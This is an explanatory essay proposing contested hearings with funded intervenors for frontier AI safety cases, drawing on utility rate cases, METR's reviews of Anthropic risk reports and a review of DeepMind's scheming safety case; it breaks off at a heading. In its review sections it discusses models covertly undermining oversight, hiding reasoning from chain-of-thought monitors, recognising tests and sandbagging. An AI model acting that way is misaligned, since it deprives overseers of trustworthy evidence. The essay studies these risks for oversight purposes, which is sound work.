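# Contested hearings with funded intervenors as a way to test AI safety cases

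## What are a safety case and a contested hearing?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear operators, petrochemical companies and railways write safety cases for their regulators, and since 2024 researchers and some developers have applied the idea to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A contested hearing is a formal proceeding in which opposing parties present evidence and the decision must be based on the record they make. State commissions in the United States use such hearings to decide what electricity, gas and water companies may charge, and some states pay groups that represent customers to take part. Under the proposal, a frontier AI developer would have to defend its safety case in a contested hearing against opponents with the money and legal rights to test it.

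### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments give reasons to think the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds.

In their own sketch, for example, a developer wants to offer a model to anyone with a free online account. The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, which the sketch defines as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This claim rests on an "inability argument", that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument splits into several red lines, each a dangerous capability that the model must not have. The supporting evidence consists of the developer's test results,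 a report from outside testers who tried to provoke dangerous behavior, expert opinions on where the lines belong, and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to the model's abilities.

Suppose that one red line is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that the evidence is a set of laboratory-planning questions which the model mostly got wrong. Someone then points out that the testers ran the model without a search tool, which customers will have. The test result is still correct, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the model lacks the ability, so the top claim loses some of its support. This objection is a defeater, a specific doubt that, if it holds, breaks or weakens a step in a safety case. The developer might answer it by running the questions again with the tool, or by narrowing the scope and withholding search from customers. If it can do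 neither, the case fails at that step, however good the rest of the document is.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. At the time, companies in dangerous industries usually showed that they were safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases made companies responsible for that examination. In nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemicals, and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a license to build or operate, according to Buhl and colleagues. The aerospace and defense industries also adopted safety cases.

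Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics reply that an adequate case is very difficult to write and just as difficult to review, so a bad one can give false assurance. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that exists to confirm a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk producing paper safety because they tend to test a finished model, find no serious problem and base their safety argument on that. They point out that an aircraft maker relies on engineering decisions made throughout development, not only on its test planes not having crashed.

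If that criticism is right, it matters a lot who reads the safety case and what they can ask for. Review involves judgment, and Buhl and colleagues warn that this could let an inadequate case pass or let a regulator favor the company. They also note that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the regulator's work.

### What AI developers claim

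The nearest thing to a safety case that frontier developers publish is a risk report, in which a developer describes the risks of its models and explains why it judges them acceptable. Developers do not usually title these documents "safety case". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated four threats. It rated the risk that a model would sabotage an organization that uses it "very low but not negligible", and the risk from models that automate research "very low". It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones in the hands of better-resourced groups low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

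These are forecasts, and they tend to rest on a few types of reasons: the model cannot do the harmful thing, safeguards would stop it, or the model would not use the ability it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, contains a claim of the first type. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one.

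The longer arguments look a lot like the tree in the textbook example. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways its developer would find unethical or clearly objectionable) has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim. Anthropic has not seen severe, widespread misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is none, which is good reasoning only if the models could not have hidden it. The blogger thezvi, in a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic itself accepts that many other claims fail if Claim 1 is false. The report therefore shows where a defeater would do the most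 damage, and its listed limitations include the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

It is unclear whether anyone can press the point. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review, but it relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

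The scope of these documents and their changing risk ratings would both matter in a hearing. A classical safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas Anthropic describes its February report as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

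### A rate case, step by step

A utility usually has no competitor in its area, so a state commission has to approve its prices, in a proceeding called a rate case. The Michigan Public Service Commission compares it to a courtroom trial, with lawyers for each party and an administrative law judge presiding, except that there is no jury and the commissioners make the final decision. Details vary by state. The account below mostly follows Illinois, where the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group that has fought rate cases since 1984, has published a month-by-month guide to the process.

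The company begins by filing a request with hundreds of pages of testimony and accounts from its managers and consultants, including predictions of its costs. For example, Consumers Energy's *Electric Rate Case U-21870* (2026) summarizes a Michigan request from June 2025 that used a "test year" ending in April 2027, so the commission had to judge costs that the company had mostly not yet incurred. Filing also sets a deadline for the commission's decision, which in Illinois is 11 months later.

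An intervenor is a party, other than the applicant and the regulator's staff, admitted to the hearing with rights to take part. In Illinois, the Citizens Utility Board is an intervenor automatically under a 1983 statute, and the state attorney general may join any case. Everyone else, including the City of Chicago, must petition. Labor unions sometimes intervene to support a rate increase because their members' jobs depend on it. In California, any individual or group may become a party by demonstrating an interest and showing how their participation would be of benefit, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *How Parties Participate in and Inform the General Rate Case Process* (2026). Vermont is stricter with individual customers. A state department already represents them, and a customer who wants to intervene must show an interest that differs from that of similar customers,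 according to the Vermont Public Utility Commission's *Rate Case Procedures*.

Discovery, the right of a party to obtain documents and answers from another party before the hearing, takes up roughly the first four months of a case in Illinois and continues after that. Parties send each other data requests, often with the help of the expert witnesses who will later testify. They typically have about four weeks to reply at first, then three, then two, and by the end only a few days. Neither the judge nor the public sees any of this material unless a party attaches it to testimony, and some of it stays confidential even then.

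Testimony in a rate case is mostly written. The regulator's staff and the intervenors file theirs in about months five to seven, pointing out assumptions they think are unreasonable and errors in the company's figures. The company files a rebuttal or admits a mistake. Staff and intervenors respond, and the company makes the final filing, called "surrebuttal".

The evidentiary hearing follows. Witnesses testify under oath, a court reporter records their testimony, and lawyers for the other parties may cross-examine them. In Washington State, the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *The Legal Process* describes up to three rounds of hearings in a major case, each lasting up to a week if the case is highly contested and involves a lot of money. In Illinois the hearing is often a formality. The Citizens Utility Board reports that there is usually no live cross-examination, because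 most parties have run out of questions after months of discovery and five rounds of testimony. In an ordinary rate case, parties with the right to demand answers have done most of their questioning in writing weeks earlier, so a hearing on an AI safety case might likewise involve little live questioning of a developer's chief scientist.

After the hearing, the parties file briefs arguing from the evidence and the law, then reply to each other's briefs. The judge writes a proposed order that goes through the contested issues one by one. Parties who think the judge got something wrong file exceptions with their preferred wording. The commissioners then issue the final order, which in Illinois usually differs little from the judge's proposal. They must base their decision on evidence, not on hunches or private conversations with company executives. The Washington Utilities and Transportation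 Commission explains that by law it cannot change rates without legal evidence to support the decision.

A party that loses can ask the commission to reconsider and then go to court. In Illinois it has 30 days to seek a rehearing, which the commission sometimes grants. Court appeals are rare. Many disputes never reach a rehearing or an appeal because the parties can settle some or all of the issues. Even when parties settle, the Vermont Public Utility Commission generally holds a hearing to ask questions about the settlement.

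In a recent Michigan case, DTE Electric, which serves the Detroit area, asked for an extra $574 million a year. The news site BridgeDetroit reported that the state attorney general, who intervenes on behalf of customers, filed testimony in favor of $158.4 million. In February 2026 the commission allowed $242.4 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *MPSC Approves $242.4 Million DTE Electric Rate Hike* (2026) attributes the reduction in part to the office's advocacy. That may be right, but the figures alone cannot show it, because the commission's staff also examined the request and a utility may ask for more than it expects to get.

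### Who must prove what, and who may speak

The burden of proof is the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence falls short. In a rate case, the utility carries it. The Vermont Public Utility Commission must find that the proposed rates are "just and reasonable" before approving them, and opponents do not have to prove them unreasonable. In a safety case, the developer carries the burden. Buhl and colleagues start by assuming that a system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

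Deadlines complicate the burden of proof. If the Vermont commission opens an investigation and suspends a private utility's new rates but doesn't issue a final order within seven months, the utility may charge the rates it requested. In Washington, proposed rates take effect after 30 days unless the commission acts. The company therefore has to prove its case only if the regulator hears it in time. A similar rule would be a poor fit for safety cases, because a missed deadline is no reason to think a system is safe.

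The regulator's staff work for the commission, but in Washington they take part in the case much as the other parties do. An economist might assess whether the company needs a new facility, an accountant might go through its taxes, and both file written testimony and face cross-examination on it. In Wisconsin, staff also develop their own alternative proposals, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *Overview of the Rate Case Process*. The Washington commissioners get separate help with the decision from their legal counsel, an accounting adviser and the judge. So the company faces some expert opposition to its figures even without intervenors, and evidence is needed to show what intervenors add.

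Members of the public can also speak without becoming parties. In Washington, public witnesses testify under oath, and their comments become part of the evidentiary record. In Vermont, anyone may write to the commission, speak at a public hearing, or watch the evidentiary hearing. But commenters cannot make the company answer them, because only parties can take part in discovery and cross-examine witnesses. For example, someone who suspects that a utility has overstated its repair costs can say so in a letter, but would have to be an intervenor to request the invoices through discovery.

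A utility hires lawyers and experts for a hearing and typically passes the cost on to its customers. Small customers and public-interest groups often cannot afford to take part, and FTI Consulting's *State Approaches to Intervenor Compensation* (2021) gives this as the main reason for paying intervenors. Most states have a consumer advocate, a public office that represents customers, but these offices often lack the resources to participate fully in every case and do not argue for each group's particular concerns.

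### The proposal

Under the proposal, a frontier AI developer would file its safety case with a public body before a major decision, such as releasing a model, and defend it in a contested hearing. The body would admit intervenors, some of whom would have funding for lawyers and technical experts. Intervenors could demand test results and internal documents through discovery. Protective orders would let named people see confidential evidence, with penalties for disclosing it. Intervenors would file their defeaters as written testimony and could cross-examine the people who wrote the safety case. A presiding officer, the judge or board that runs the hearing, would make the first decision, in writing and on the record, on whether the developer had shown that its system is safe enough for the stated use. The developer would bear the burden of proof throughout.

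Most of the evidence on whether this would work comes from utility cases, in which a commission sets prices. It can pick a number between what the company wants and what the opponents want, as Michigan's did. If it picks badly, customers or shareholders lose money until the next case, which may come soon. DTE had won an earlier increase of $217 million in January 2025, only 13 months before. The commission's forecasts can also be checked fairly quickly against the next year's actual costs. A forecast of catastrophe can't be checked that way. If a developer puts the risk at one in ten million per year and the true figure is one in ten thousand, decades will probably pass without an event to reveal the mistake, and if there is one, no later order can undo the harm.

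The subject of an AI safety case also changes faster than that of a rate case. Power plants and grids last for decades, so the next rate case will concern much of the same equipment as the last. Consumers Energy filed its request on June 2, 2025 and received a final order almost ten months later, on March 27, 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 report concentrated on a model called Claude Opus 4.6. By April 7 the company had published Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The August report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased, somewhat more capable model, and the September system card covered Mythos 5.1. A hearing on the February report that ran as long as the Consumers Energy case would have finished around December, after Anthropic had reported on several newer models. How much that delay matters depends on how much of the argument carries over from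 one model to the next. By Anthropic's account some of it does, since one of the sub-claims in the August report rests on the company's experience with earlier models.

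## Who checks frontier AI safety cases now, and what do they find?

External reviewers check frontier AI safety cases, mostly on terms that the developer agrees to. No public body holds hearings on these safety cases. Much of the published work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. METR lists each objection and grades its seriousness, so its reviews show fairly well what a well-informed outsider finds in a developer's argument. For comparison, another team has reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case with almost no help from the company.

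### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February risk report rated the risk from models that automate research "very low". A model that can do research by itself could speed up dangerous work, including the development of stronger AI. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the reasoning behind that rating.

Anthropic started from the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model the rating covered, could not fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic understands AI research better than any other field, so it treated this as an early proxy for research elsewhere. If the model cannot yet do a junior AI researcher's job, it is presumably not about to automate weapons research either, so the risk is low for now.

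A developer would normally support the first step with tests, but Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the results no longer ruled much out. The company instead relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks). The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

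An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would therefore have ticked the same box. Even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have thought the odds were nearly even, which is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants gave other answers at first, and Anthropic contacted them. It wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But it told the reviewers in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that it thought this person was "clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR objected that Anthropic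 had counted a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one never answered directly.

The reviewers also worried that the survey had biased employees' answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and they may have felt some pressure to give a lower-risk answer in conversation. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well even with a better questionnaire, because its own randomized trials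 had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

Two further objections concerned the logic and would stand even if the survey had been perfect. First, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that models would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. Second, it ruled out only full automation. AI progress could still accelerate enormously if models did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction.

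METR concluded that the evidence in the report did not establish the "very low" rating. It still agreed with the rating, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 supported it and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. The reviewers would likely have disagreed with the rating if they had relied on the original report alone.

A hearing held before release could not have used evidence from months of public use. METR's tests could have been ready in time, and might have been enough, but a presiding officer who had only Anthropic's evidence should probably have found that the company had not met its burden of proof. The rating would still have been right, as far as anyone can tell. A hearing that works properly will sometimes reject a true claim because the developer has argued for it badly, and the developer would then have to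 return with a better survey or better tests.

The review began on March 6, 2026, when Anthropic shared a non-public supplement with a small METR team, and took a little over seven weeks. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14, and two final versions on April 27. The first version assessed the report as it then stood. The second anticipated corrections, and in it METR dropped its complaint about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to fix the wording. Neither version covers the risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic had published by then.

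METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic check the review for sensitive information before publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR says this was because the process was still a pilot, and it hopes to remove the veto from future agreements. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly at any time that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

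### What METR found by asking

METR's earlier reviews show more clearly the value of being able to ask questions. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Part of the reassurance came from the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Monitors can read this text for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalizes a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave out the bad parts, which makes the monitors less useful.

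METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, several of them about this kind of training pressure. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that the company was hiding anything, and it seems not to have known about this evidence until METR asked a second time. Data requests in a rate case serve the same purpose as METR's follow-up.

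METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check those answers against what employees believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact other employees as well. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, a much weaker check than cross-examination under oath, and found no substantial inconsistencies in that person's account. The reviewers also asked how Anthropic had estimated the growth between models in "effective compute", a measure of training resources that adjusts for better algorithms. Anthropic gave an explanation, but the reviewers could not directly verify the numbers.

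Many of the objections led to changes. An earlier draft of the October 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. METR agreed in the end that the risk from both models was low.

METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026, this time about Opus 4.6. The reviewers asked more than two dozen questions about specific passages. In response, Anthropic explained how it had scanned its training environments for dangerous incentives, which led METR to downgrade one objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, although staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. It also told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems,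 and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

METR again accepted the overall rating, "very low but not negligible". One of its two main objections was that Opus 4.6 might recognize tests and behave differently in them, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. The other was that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey to put an upper limit on what the model could do. The reviewers marked themselves "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR added in its summary that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

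In all three reviews, METR found significant problems with the reasoning but agreed with the conclusion. It never used its most severe grade, which is for issues serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion. The models may have been too weak to do much harm, in which case even a mediocre argument would reach the right conclusion. That explanation becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. A reviewer that depends on the company's cooperation may also be reluctant to give its harshest verdict. METR was blunt about the survey and explained why it agreed, which counts against this second explanation, but three reviews of one company cannot rule it out.

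METR has since piloted a different arrangement with several companies at once, in which the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide publication, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but cautions that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

### Reviewing DeepMind from the outside

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. DeepMind tested Gemini on tasks meant to measure these abilities and concluded that it did not have them to the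 necessary degree.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people worked on the review about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on public documents. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, a safety engineering technique that counteracts the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case.

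The first problem was with DeepMind's main claim, that the model could not cause "severe harm," because the company did not define the term. In other work it had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had said that society should decide which harms count. The reviewers answered that DeepMind still had to state the scale of harm its case covered. They defined severe harm themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

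It was also unclear whether the system covered by the case was only the model or included the tools and memory that employees might connect to it. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a small research group or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to make any decisions or had intended it as research.

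The reviewers then went through the argument element by element and listed defeaters. One of the most damaging concerned DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind had labeled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with an intuitive analogy, and they looked for counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to a privileged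 system caused the harm without stealth when the normal checks failed once.

Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so the argument rests mainly on the CrowdStrike case. DeepMind could do little to defend the premise by replying that both incidents were accidents, whereas its case is about deliberate sabotage. If one careless change can do this much damage under ordinary oversight, a deliberate one presumably can too, and whoever made it would not have to stay hidden for long. In a contested hearing, DeepMind would have had to answer this point on the record.

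The reviewers found the test results somewhat stronger. They judged them moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the two abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind also had not proved that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose.

Barrett and colleagues spent much of the four person-months reconstructing material that DeepMind may already have had, such as a description of the whole system and a list of the ways it could cause harm. They saw some benefit in this, because reviewers who do their own analysis first are less swayed by the developer's. But they note that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. An intervenor in a rate case would have sent a data request for it. They also applied a demanding standard, judging the document as if a deployment decision depended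 on it, and they regard its gaps as typical of the field.

Barrett's team, working mostly from public documents, found undefined terms, missing steps and a doubtful premise. METR found similar problems, but it learned of the missing survey answer and the pressure on the chain of thought only because Anthropic answered its questions. If this pattern holds, public comment by skilled people would reveal many of the logical defeaters in a safety case, and discovery would be needed mostly for the factual ones.

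### OpenAI's dissent reports

OpenAI has proposed doing some of this arguing earlier and inside the company. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, states that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep emerging as models improve, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as aviation or nuclear power. Starting during training partly answers the criticism that AI developers write their safety arguments only after the model is finished.

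*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's guidelines provide for checking a training run's safety case. Once the case is ready, another team member looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk in a "dissent report". The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors are to have enough access to verify the case's contents. If a priority safety alert goes unacknowledged for too long, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

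The dissent report resembles an intervenor's testimony in that the other side must answer it. But its author works for the company whose plans it criticizes, and that company's executives make the decision. To dissent under those conditions, an employee needs some confidence that it is safe. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October, they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

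### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the leaders of several frontier companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this material and report their conclusions, closing the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. Rate cases use discovery to try to narrow the same kind of information asymmetry.

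More than 100 researchers and organization leaders had already set out what they would consider credible, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18. They want evaluators that the companies do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. The evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees and be able to talk to staff one on one, go directly to the board, and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process. They should also have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding they can count on even if their findings are unflattering.

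A utility lawyer would recognize much of this list. Where the scheme works, a statute or a judge gives a funded intervenor access to documents, limits on secrecy, and funding that continues even after an unwelcome conclusion. Under the letter's approach, these come mostly from a contract with the company, although the signatories want such conditions to be codified and enforced over time. Some signatories run evaluation organizations and so have an interest in the demand for evaluators. The signatories do not present embedding as sufficient, and also ask for broader outside oversight.

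Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is closer to the idea of a safety case. Apollo, which studies scheming, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. At the end of September, it warned that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

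Access soon became a problem. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. On December 5, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Six Apollo evaluators were supposed to spend four months at OpenAI and write two public reports. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the complaint mischaracterized the initial access and that the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions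 during ongoing discussions.

Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and the talks may still produce an agreement, but nobody has the authority to rule on the dispute. In a rate case, a party that thinks a utility is withholding documents can ask the judge to order their release, but Apollo could only negotiate, go public or walk away. Even a body with formal authority may not use it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, was entitled to request an external review of the August risk report but, as thezvi noted, had not done so.

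### What the law lets outsiders do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to use outside evaluators. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which are exempt from public-records requests. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A group that suspects a developer of publishing a misleading assessment can write to the attorney general, but the law gives it no right to the developer's documents.

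New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the California model fairly closely. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law lets an outside group question a developer's staff at a hearing, or appeal if the state accepts a weak assessment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws as common safeguards that other states should adopt. His long list of measures that OpenAI supports includes assessors, auditors and incident reports, but not hearings.

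The European Union has given its regulator more power. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint about its developer, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a serious risk. But the Act gives the complaining company no right to see the documents the Commission obtains or to question the developer about them. A developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review a fine, but the Act gives members of the public no matching right to challenge the Commission for not imposing one.

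The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a US House bill, so it gives nobody any rights yet. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and a member has to reintroduce it. Lehane has called for mandatory national requirements and urged Congress to act before it adjourns. The British Parliament is at an earlier stage. The House of Commons business committee published a report, *Guardrails for growth*, on November 18, 2026, but the committee can only make recommendations, and the government usually has two months to reply.

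Several state bills would bring in private auditors. California's SB 813 would establish a process for designating independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration, independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors. OpenAI supported both bills, which had passed the legislature by September 9 and were headed to the governor. Massachusetts was considering a frontier safety bill with independent audits. Such rules could address some weaknesses of current reviews, such as reviewers having other business interests in the company. But a single examiner would still do the questioning, and anyone with a different suspicion about the model would depend on that examiner to pursue it.

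## Do opposing parties find out more than a neutral examiner?

In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present the evidence while the judge mostly listens. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge or another neutral person investigates. A contested hearing is mostly adversarial, while a review by METR or a private auditor is closer to inquisitorial. Economists have worked out conditions under which opponents should reveal more than a neutral examiner. Researchers have compared the two procedures in the laboratory since the 1970s, with mixed results.

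### What a regulator can learn from silence

A regulator does not always need opposing parties to find out what a company knows. Suppose a company has tested its product and received a score from 0 to 10. It can keep the score secret but cannot forge it, and the regulator knows that the test took place. A company with a 10 will publish it, so the regulator can assume that a company that publishes nothing scored at most 9. A company with a 9 therefore does better by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on, until only a company with a 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. A regulator that treats silence as the worst possible result therefore learns every score.

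Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the issue and the parties' preferences. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough to make up for it, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because some party will then want to reveal whatever another wants to hide.

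This reasoning applies only when the decision-maker can check the missing fact and the opponent has it or can get it. A company's silence is also harder to interpret if the company may never have run the test, because outsiders can't tell a hidden bad result from an untested danger.

### Paying one investigator to look both ways

Someone also has to look for the facts. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be hard to motivate one person to search for evidence on both sides.

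For example, suppose a regulator can approve an AI model for general release, refuse it, or allow a limited release. Limited release is the right choice if there is no strong evidence either way, or strong evidence on both sides. One search looks for strong evidence for approval, and a separate search looks for strong evidence for refusal. Each costs $10,000 and has a 30% chance of success. The regulator can't see how hard anyone searched, so it can only offer a bonus that depends on the final decision.

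Suppose the regulator offers a single investigator a bonus whenever the decision is something other than limited release. With one search, the investigator earns the bonus 30% of the time. With both searches, the chance is 42%, because one search must succeed and the other must fail (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The extra search costs $10,000 but adds only 12 percentage points, since strong evidence on both sides leads to the same decision as no evidence. The bonus has to be about $83,300 to make the extra search worthwhile, so the regulator pays an average of $35,000 for $20,000 worth of work. If each search had a 50% chance of success, no bonus would be large enough. A bonus for limited release would be no better, because the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

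Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates, and each earns a bonus if the decision goes their way. An advocate who searches wins when their own search succeeds and their opponent's fails, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of about $47,600 covers the cost of the search, and the regulator pays the two advocates an average of $20,000 in total.

The single investigator also has a reason to hide evidence. An investigator who has found a strong reason to refuse the model would lose the bonus by reporting an equally strong reason to approve it. An advocate has the same temptation, but an opponent has a reason to look for whatever the advocate leaves out.

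This advantage depends on the regulator being unable to pay for evidence directly. If it could recognize good evidence and pay for each piece, one investigator would have a reason to look for evidence on both sides. The example also leaves out professional pride and reputation, which may keep a neutral investigator working when the bonus does not.

### Who should lose when nobody can prove anything

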